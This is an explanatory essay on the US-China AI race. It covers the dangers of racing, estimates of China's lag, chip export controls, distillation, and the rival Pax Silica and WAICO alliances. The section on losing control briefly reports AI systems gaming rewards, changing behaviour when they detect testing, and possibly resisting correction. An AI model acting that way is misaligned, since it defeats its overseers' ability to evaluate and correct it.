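The study is good evidence that governments fitted the same event to the policies they already had, but weaker evidence that words caused those policies. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model cannot have prompted the decision. His adviser David Sacks later cited the model as proof that Trump was right. Reddit and Zhihu users are also not typical of either public, and one engineer's scepticism on Zhihu does not show that Beijing shares the doubt. Still, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3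 in July 2026, people in Washington and Silicon Valley again asked who was winning.

### Three dangers of racing

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that the United States has more to lose by provoking a race than by avoiding one, and they identified three dangers.

The first risk of race rhetoric is being overtaken, since at most one country can win and it may not be the one that started the race. China spends much less than the United States on frontier AI today, but if American rhetoric frightened Beijing into an all-out effort, the American lead could shrink.

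The second danger is war. A race would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A state that feared falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, known as Dead Hand. AI capabilities are also much harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each country could overestimate its own strength and both could enter a war expecting to win.

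A country might also attack to stop its rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt this, since leaders tend to treat superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power's data centres over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible leap in a rival's AI might alarm it as much. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because the greater the advantage a country stands to gain, the stronger its rival's motive to stop it.

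The third danger is losing control of AI, which differs from the other two because it threatens the winner of the race as well as the loser. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them for good results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Some frontier models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour, so passing a test is weaker evidence than it once was. A system much cleverer than people might resist correction if its goals differed even slightly from theirs. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance of AI that seeks power by 2043.

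Racing makes the third danger worse. A developer that skips safety work can build a powerful system sooner than one that does not. A race also draws researchers and money away from safety, makes each country keep its methods secret, and discourages the two countries from studying the problem together. Governments become reluctant to regulate their companies, and the Trump administration already cites foreign competition as a reason not to.

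A race also gives the least cautious developer too much influence. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe. If any one of them can release it, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Competition raises the odds further because it gives each developer a motive to conclude that the system is safe.

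Some people who promoted the race have described the same problem. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, recalled the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

### If one country slows down alone

The obvious objection is that a country that slows down alone loses the lead, perhaps to a government that cares less about safety. For the same reason, Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to leave time for safety work.

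Rendall and colleagues answer that a lead helps only if the leading country uses it that way, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. Aschenbrenner also assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first, then accept American terms or lose its ability to resist. Katzke and Futerman add that a government with a monopoly on superintelligence could use it against its own citizens.

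These replies weaken the case for racing, but they don't show that one country can safely slow down alone. A country that paused for years could well lose its lead, and its rival might be no more careful. A pause by either country also could not last forever, because better algorithms will probably make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware.

Rendall and colleagues therefore put more weight on the United States doing more research on keeping AI under control and publishing the results, which would not require anyone to slow down. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, Washington similarly told Moscow about permissive action links, the locks that stop unauthorised people from using nuclear weapons.

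A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army or a company, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful. Publishing safety research could therefore help China catch up a little. That would set the United States back much less than stopping work on frontier models, and it would leave the country ahead in chips and data centres.

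How much a country would lose by pausing depends on how quickly its rival could close the gap. If China needed a year to match the best American models, the United States could spend several months on safety tests and still be ahead, but if China needed only three months, the United States would lose its lead.

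## Whether the leading country can stay ahead

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who used to build AI systems for the US government, argue that three questions should decide American AI policy. In their Foreign Affairs essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they ask how quickly a follower can catch up, whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, and whether China is racing to build the best models. If AI levels off, its progress would stall for a time, and it could be superb at mathematics or coding but would remain poor at other things. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

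| World | AI progress | Copying | China | Main task for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Get there first and reduce the danger with China |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Use a long lead in a way that others can trust |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build defences against AI that many will have |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a short lead to strengthen defences |
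| 5 | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep up research and spread AI at home and abroad |
| 6 | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Make AI safe and share the gains |
| 7 | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems before Chinese ones |
| 8 | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American systems the world's default |

World One resembles the cold war argument. Whoever reached superintelligence first could keep an economic and military lead for a long time, so Washington might combine public money and private laboratories in a second Manhattan Project. Washington would also tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them and guard models and data centres against theft. Both countries would fear losing control of the technology, which would give them a reason to agree to slow down. Sullivan and Feldman expect any such agreement to be fragile, since each side could gain a great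 deal by breaking it.

World Seven is closer to the adoption argument. China is still racing, but its companies can copy every advance quickly and no advance is decisive, so secrecy achieves little. Private investors hold back because imitators take most of the profit. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States should in this case publish or widely license safe versions of its models and help pay for data centres abroad, so that other countries build on American systems. Export controls would be less useful, and in extreme cases they could hinder this strategy.

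A government that mistook World Seven for World One would spend heavily to protect secrets about to leak. If it made the opposite mistake, it could give away a lead its rival could not otherwise close. Sullivan and Feldman advise Washington to plan for the world it thinks most likely, then check that the plan would not be disastrous in the most dangerous ones.

Washington can also use export controls to make copying harder, but how much they help depends on why copying is easy. Sullivan and Feldman think chip controls would be almost useless if China had good chips of its own. If China was catching up through theft or distillation, the controls could still slow it down.

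Nobody can yet answer the first of the three questions, but researchers can measure the second. On the third, the evidence suggests that Beijing is putting adoption first.

### How far behind China is

Catch-up time is the number of months a follower needs to match a leading model. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index, takes the best Chinese score on a given day and counts the months since an American model first beat that score. A Chinese model overtook GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after its release. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and never fell below four.

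The US government's testing centre, CAISI, found a similar gap in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts the model about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI estimated each model's ability from the questions it solved. DeepSeek V4 scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, which means GPT-5.5 had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task.

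The tests DeepSeek chose had put V4 only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and some of them are not public, so developers cannot easily train for them. The measured gap depended heavily on the choice of tests. V4 scored 90% against GPT-5.5's 96% on GPQA Diamond, a well-known public science test, but 44% against 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

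In late May Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. This estimate and the estimate of eight months are both careful, so the difference between them suggests how uncertain any single figure is.

Kimi K3 then seemed to close the gap. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with roughly 300 employees, released it on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot says makes it the largest open-weight model in the world (The Indian Express, *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*). It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites, and the next day Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).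 But Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Kimi K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

A week later, the British and American governments' testing institutes published a joint study of Kimi K3's hacking skills, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside Google's Chrome browser and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. The American models took full control of the target in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American models. The institutes had switched off the American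 models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got those results.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated that the model was at least four months behind and more likely six. He also noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index lay exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. On that evidence, Kimi K3 was about as good as anyone should have expected from a Chinese model in July 2026. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that by mid-September it had dropped to ninth on Artificial Analysis's ranking, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had all released new models.

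Figures from late 2026 on how far Chinese models trail American ones seem to contradict each other. In October Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on LiveBench, a public test, with 81.1 points against 83.4 for Anthropic's model. The gap had been 15% earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But on 27 November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Artificial Analysis had scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, at 47. A week later EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave a smaller gap of 11 or 12 points.

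Much of the contradiction comes from the tests. Artificial Analysis had recently revised its index, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. A gap in points is also hard to interpret, because one more point may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another. A gap in months avoids this problem, but the most recent careful estimate of that kind covers only cyber skills. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

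Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead over China in late 2026, though published figures run from about three months to nine. China was more than a year behind in early 2024. Since then the gap has narrowed and moved between about four and eight months, with no clear sign that it is about to close. These comparisons cover only released models, so the real American lead may be longer. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, used unreleased models to find the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December.

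### Why the same gap matters more now

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In March 2025 METR estimated that this length had been doubling about every seven months. In November 2026 it reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a follower trails by a fixed number of months, the leader's models can handle tasks 2^(gap ÷ doubling time) times as long as the follower's can.

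| Gap | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 6.5 months | 1.9 times | 3.5 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |

Suppose the best American model can finish a task that would take a person 24 hours. If the best Chinese model is 6.5 months behind, it could handle a task of nearly 13 hours at the slower pace of progress, but only about seven hours at the faster one, even without China slowing down. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now".

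The calculation assumes that Chinese models trail by as much on long tasks as they do on Epoch's and CAISI's tests, which is plausible but unproven. The calculation also measures what a model can do, and a company that only needs a customer-service chatbot may not care whether a model can work for seven hours or 24. The gap matters most in fields such as hacking and AI research, where the hardest tasks are worth the most.

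Some Americans want a lead long enough to allow a slowdown. Amodei has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China, and should keep that lead as large as possible. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), Qian concludes that the implicit answer is always "larger", so a wider gap would not by itself persuade Washington to slow down.

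### Four years of chip controls

The main American tool for widening the gap is export controls on chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad rules on 7 October 2022. BIS later said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture chips "critical for military advantage". The rules covered chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly, since developers train large models on thousands of chips working together. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a chip with slower links to other chips.

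In October 2023 BIS replaced its link-speed test with one based on computing power per unit of chip area, which brought the H800 under the controls, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. BIS also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop traders from passing chips on to China, and restricted more types of chip-making equipment. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated more slowly but had plenty of fast memory, so it was better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

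Trump has both tightened and loosened export controls. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which halted sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. By December Trump was willing to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%. His administration had also stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden regulation of January 2025 that required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many some countries could import (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*).

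Chinese companies could still legally use the best chips by renting computing power abroad. Since October 2023 exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. The rule did not expressly mention data centres, such as those in Malaysia, that kept the chips and rented out their computing power. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

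The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to end this. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a small fraction of the computing power in the clusters that train frontier models. Operators cannot get around the limit by splitting a customer's work between linked data centres. Those that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule does not apply to the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

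It also applies to chips that left the United States years ago. According to The National Law Review, a foreign data centre operator that starts renting installed chips to a Chinese company above the limit needs permission for the change of use. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and a refusal to provide this information counts as a warning sign.

The rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, and it asked Congress for new powers over remote access. It now says the 2023 rules already covered such rentals. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant change of policy. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because the BIS announcement credits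 the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

Washington is thus following policies that suit different worlds. Letting Chinese companies apply to buy H200s for use in China makes sense if copying is easy and the contest is over market share, as in World Seven. The remote-access rule, under which a data centre in Malaysia needs a licence to rent a thousand H200s to a Chinese company, makes sense if compute gives a lasting lead.

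### What the controls have done to China's compute

The controls have had a clear effect on hardware. Since 2022 the United States has added about seven times as much AI compute as China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new computing capacity doubles every nine months. At that pace, the United States had a seventh of its present compute a little over two years ago, which puts China roughly two years behind in compute. Its models are only six to eight months behind.

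Huawei's next chip will do little to change this. The Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion simple operations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 35 quadrillion, or up to 50 quadrillion when running finished models. By Tom's Hardware's figures, matching one Rubin would take about 17 Ascend chips. Rubin also moves data to and from its memory about five times as fast. Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together, but it would have to produce them first, and its output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's.

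Smuggling fills part of the gap. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with scheming to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips. Megaspeed rents computing power in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, so it may have used both smuggling and rental, according to Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, but the board reinstated him less than two weeks later.

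Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute, which counts smuggled and rented chips, is about a quarter higher than Epoch AI's. If the two estimates were directly comparable, smuggling and renting would add about a quarter to China's compute, which would still leave it far behind the United States.

The November rule has had little time to work, and the early evidence consists of news reports. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had postponed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. If both reports are right, Chinese companies were depending on rented chips and have not yet found a replacement.

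### How much Chinese companies copy

Besides using more compute, a developer can build a strong model through distillation. It sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never gets the stronger model's parameters, but it avoids much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

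On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the NSA and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation of American models, according to The Korea Times. Several leading Chinese companies deny that distillation explains their progress.

Distillation probably contributed to Kimi K3, but it cannot have been the main reason for the model's strength. Mowshowitz, who is no defender of Moonshot, thinks the company clearly distilled Anthropic's Claude but that this was "nothing close to the whole story", and he gives more weight to the model's size. Michiel Bakker, an AI researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that the results seemed impossible to explain by distillation alone, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs to*.

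Kimi K3 did much worse on the hacking tests than on general tests, and The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. One plausible reason is that American companies' safeguards block most requests for working attacks, so a copier would collect very few examples. But Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking skills, and the test results are consistent with both explanations.

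American companies have since made copying harder. In October, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and developers now hide more of their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful training material. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling as a result. If distillation has been important, these measures should widen the gap in 2027. The remote-access rule should widen it too, so it will be hard to tell which did more. Neither can explain much of the gap in November's scores, because developers had trained the models tested earlier.

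### Whether controls slow China or push it to catch up

The week before Kimi K3 came out, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, later cited that line as an example of a mistaken Western consensus that computing power determines capability. She argued that Moonshot built its own software, Mooncake, because it had too few chips and needed to get more out of them. On this view, the export controls led Chinese companies to become more efficient. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence similarly thinks that China's skill at adapting models to the hardware it has could make the controls less effective.

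Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, agreed that a talented team had made up for much of Moonshot's shortage. But he pointed out that Chinese companies could easily rent chips abroad, which made part of the controls pointless. That is a reason to close the loophole, as Washington has since tried to do. It also means that Kimi K3 is weak evidence of how Chinese companies would perform without American chips.

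Qian thinks that China's supposed advantages cannot make up for its shortage of chips. China has more electricity than the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity is no help without advanced chips and memory. Chinese researchers are not returning home in large numbers either. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian thinks the chip shortage itself discourages researchers from returning, because they have less freedom to try new ideas at a Chinese company.

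Efficiency gains are also of limited help to China in catching up, because American companies can use the methods Chinese companies publish, and they have about seven times as much compute. A Chinese lead in efficiency would have to be large and secret to offset the American lead in chips, but Chinese companies publish many of their methods.

The controls may hurt China more when it runs models than when it trains them. A company trains a model once but needs chips for every customer who uses it, and Somaia said that a small laboratory might build a frontier model without being able to afford to serve it. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and used to advise the US government, thinks the chip shortage partly explains why China allows its companies to give away strong models. Companies that cannot serve foreign customers from their own data centres can still let them run the models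 on other people's chips. He attributes only about a quarter of the policy to the shortage and the rest to Beijing's failure to see the risks. If he is right, American controls have helped Chinese models spread abroad, the opposite of what Washington wanted.

The case that export controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency is strongest in hardware and software tools. Chinese chipmakers have won most of their home market, partly because Nvidia cannot sell its best products there, and the revenue helps pay for their next designs. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, which is slow and expensive work that a company with unlimited access to Nvidia chips would have little reason to do.

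So far the controls have slowed China more than they have helped it. Chinese companies have still built strong models, but the controls have kept China's compute small. Chinese chipmakers have grown under the controls but remain far behind Nvidia in output and performance. The balance could change in the 2030s, or sooner if China learns to make advanced memory in large quantities. Sullivan and Feldman's warning would then apply, because chip controls have almost no effect on a country with good chips of its own. A company that had already rewritten its software for Huawei's chips would also have less reason to return to Nvidia, even if Washington lifted every restriction.

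## Whether the world is splitting into two technology blocs

Export controls have caused a split between American and Chinese chips. This would become a technology cold war only if the other layers of AI also split and other countries were told to pick a side. In 2026 Washington and Beijing each recruited governments into its own AI cooperation group, and American officials drafted a letter warning governments not to join both.

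### What Pax Silica commits its members to

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica (Latin for "silicon peace"), a group meant to secure supplies of everything AI depends on, from minerals to models. The main concern is China, which does about 80% of the world's rare-earth refining and makes 70% of its lithium-ion batteries, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Bros and the Trump administration are building an AI empire* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who created the group, said that month he wanted to make America "the arsenal of AI in this century".

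Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed Pax Silica's founding declaration with the United States. By September 2026 it had 24 signatories, including India, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates and the EU, though *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, had counted 25 in August. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has endorsed the declaration without signing it, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

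Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* promise very little. They "encourage" partnerships, "seek" solutions and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They also intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against unfair trade practices, and recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on sensitive technology, so each country keeps its own export rules. The text does not mention China, and nothing in it stops a signatory from joining another group.

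A group can divide the world's trade without a binding treaty. CoCom, the West's Cold War export committee, had none, but for more than 40 years its members kept agreed lists of goods that none of them would sell freely to communist countries. Pax Silica also lacks a binding treaty, but unlike CoCom, it has no common list of restricted goods.

The EU took care to keep its own rules when it joined the US-led chip alliance Pax Silica. France held up the European Commission's request for permission to negotiate on 27 March 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. It then insisted that seven other member states had also wanted more clarification, according to Agence Europe's *'Pax Silica' and semi-conductors* (2026). France mainly objected that the plan amounted to an attempt to colonise Europe and clashed with the EU's effort to depend less on foreign suppliers. Germany, Italy and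 the Netherlands wanted to join so that Europe would show Washington a united front, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026). Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, which put more pressure on Brussels.

The member states' ambassadors approved the plan on 3 June, and the Commission signed on 23 June. According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*, the declaration would not legally bind the EU, and European export controls and screening of foreign investment would not change. The Commission would also ask Washington to confirm that Europeans could buy advanced chips without export restrictions. The EU therefore joined partly to protect its supply of American chips, and it kept full control of the two policies that members of a real bloc would most need to coordinate.

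Some members went further on 15 November, when the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). They agreed on a definition of sensitive technologies that covers goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage. They also decided to set up working groups and proposed five, including one on security.

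The definition could become the basis of a common list, but the ten countries that adopted it did not agree to stop selling anything. The ten do not include the EU or the Netherlands, home of the lithography machine maker ASML. Pax Silica now looks like an inner group of ten with a looser ring around it, and Estonia even further out as an observer since June.

The group has also built little so far. Its flagship project is a planned 4,000-acre industrial zone north of Manila. In mid-November the two governments still hoped to sign the agreement by the end of the year, according to *Pax Silica debate a 'straw man'?* (2026). Angelo Kairos dela Cruz, who runs a Philippine climate policy institute, expects his country to control only the raw materials and labour, and wants it to stay neutral while it negotiates.

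The State Department has announced a $250 million fund to support the Pax Silica group, about 0.04% of what the largest American technology companies expect to spend on AI this year. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* supports the idea but argues that members have good reason to doubt Washington will stick to it, because its tariffs are so unpredictable.

### WAICO

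Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Vietnam, Iran, Brunei, Georgia, Tanzania, Sudan, Togo and Dominica signed on 30 and 31 July, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members.

WAICO has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica. It is an intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters and a founding agreement that governments ratify. China was the first to ratify it, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*, an Italian news report. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. Members held their first summit in Beijing that month.

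But the members' planned joint work is modest. They have agreed to exchange experience, coordinate national strategies, and run joint research and training. Xi has offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing, which he probably would not have done for a military alliance.

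The membership is also too mixed for a political bloc. It includes adversaries of the United States such as Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia and South Africa, which deal with both powers. (The fullest list of founders comes from a car website, in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*.) According to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, Iran's delegate to the summit condemned the American and Israeli use of AI in the war and cited the bombing of the school in Minab. Iran's formal proposal, though, was for a department on AI ethics.

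Most countries have joined neither WAICO nor Pax Silica. WAICO has 38 members and Pax Silica has about 23, not counting the EU itself, and only one country is known to belong to both. More than 130 of the UN's 193 members are therefore in neither group, or about 110 if every EU country counts as part of Pax Silica.

### The letter telling countries to choose

Kazakhstan is the only country known to be in both groups. In June it signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington, hoping for investment, technology transfer and factories for chips and batteries, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan joins U.S.-led Pax Silica initiative*. Three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental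 AI cooperation organization* (2026).

This alarmed Washington. On 14 August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, a separate text from June that many Pax Silica members had also signed. The signatories support light regulation, joint research and private investment in data centres, and plan to explore exporting AI technology together. The statement does not commit them to avoid Chinese technology.

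Officials took a much harder line in the draft letter. According to a Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, they wrote that a country could not combine a commitment to the Pax Silica Declaration with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They told governments to "choose deliberately", because "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". They did not name China or WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways".

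The draft is good evidence that some American officials want third states to choose, a mark of a cold war, but not that Washington has made them do so. The State Department had not sent the letter by late August, according to the Egyptian news site Al Manassa, and there appears to be no later report that it did. In September *Pax Silica или WAICO*, published by Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe's Central Asian service, described Kazakhstan as reportedly under pressure to choose. Kazakhstan was not among the ten signatories in San Francisco, but neither were most other members, so its absence proves little.

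The penalty in the draft is also mild. A country that chose WAICO would lose its place in Pax Silica and its access to shared investment projects. The penalty would be far more serious if Washington also threatened to cut off chips, which most countries cannot buy in large numbers from anyone else, but Reuters found no such threat in the draft.

American officials have discouraged neutrality before. In 1956 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles called it obsolete and, except in very unusual circumstances, immoral. India stayed neutral anyway, and in those years it accepted both American wheat and a Soviet-financed steelworks. Kazakhstan borders both Russia and China and wants Western investment, so it has similar reasons to deal with everyone.

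China seems to be asking for less. Its foreign ministry says it welcomes more members, and China accepted Kazakhstan into its own group three weeks after Pax Silica did. Beijing loses little by sharing members, because a country in both groups is one Washington has not completely won over.

### Chips and models

The real division is in chips, with Chinese suppliers taking over most of their home market. But it separates China from everyone else rather than creating two blocs. Huawei cannot make enough AI chips for China, so it has few to sell to Brazil or Indonesia, which still need American ones.

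American chip rules do not follow the membership of the two groups either. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day the Commerce Department released its remote-access rule, whose licence requirements cover Singapore as well as WAICO members such as Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia. In March the Carnegie Endowment had noted that Pax Silica offered trusted partners American technology with no licensing requirements "yet". Washington evidently treats Singapore as a place from which chips can leak to China, even though Singapore is a founding member.

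AI models are much less divided than chips. Closed American models have been unavailable in China for years, but Chinese open-weight models are used almost everywhere, including in South Korea, Japan and Singapore, all founding members of Pax Silica. Developers can run the same Chinese model on Nvidia chips in Seoul and on Huawei chips in Shanghai.

Governments could still close this channel. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading models, partly for national security. If Beijing imposed them, it would be withholding the technology that makes China attractive to many countries, and developers in Pax Silica countries would have to find substitutes.

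### Three decades of AI research

Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, looked for blocs among scientists. They collected about two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them. For each year, they counted the papers that researchers from each pair of countries wrote together and how often researchers in each country cited work from the other.

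Raw counts of joint papers can mislead because some countries publish far more than others. In 2021 French researchers wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians. But France accounted for about 15% of Tunisia's joint papers and 5% of Italy's, so the tie mattered more to Tunisia.

Gallo and colleagues therefore compared each real link with what chance would produce. For each year they generated 500 random networks. In these, every country kept, on average, its real number of partners and joint papers, but the choice of partners was random. They then gave each link a score:

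z = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation

The random networks provide both the expected number and the standard deviation, a measure of how much results vary. If two countries wrote 150 papers together, and the random networks averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the score would be 2.5. The researchers treated a tie as significant if its average score over 2017–2021 was more than 2.

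On this measure, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries across South America, Europe, Africa and Asia. China had significant ties with 17, mostly neighbours or old partners such as Pakistan and Vietnam, although the two countries had a similar number of international collaborations overall.

The tie between the United States and China was not significant, although since 2008 researchers in the two countries have written more AI papers together than those in any other pair of countries. The number of joint papers kept rising, but more slowly than the two countries' total output would predict. For example, if joint papers rose from 1,000 to 3,000 while the number expected by chance rose from 1,200 to 6,000, cooperation would have fallen from 83% of the expected level to 50%.

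Gallo and colleagues also traced how the 30 most productive countries moved closer to or further from the United States and China between 2000 and 2021, counting joint papers and citations.

| Movement, 2000–2021 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Towards the United States, away from China | Britain, Germany |
| Towards both | Canada, France, Israel, Italy, Japan, Netherlands |
| Towards China, away from the United States | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan |
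| Towards China, with no clear trend towards or away from the United States | Australia, Brazil, Russia, Spain and others |

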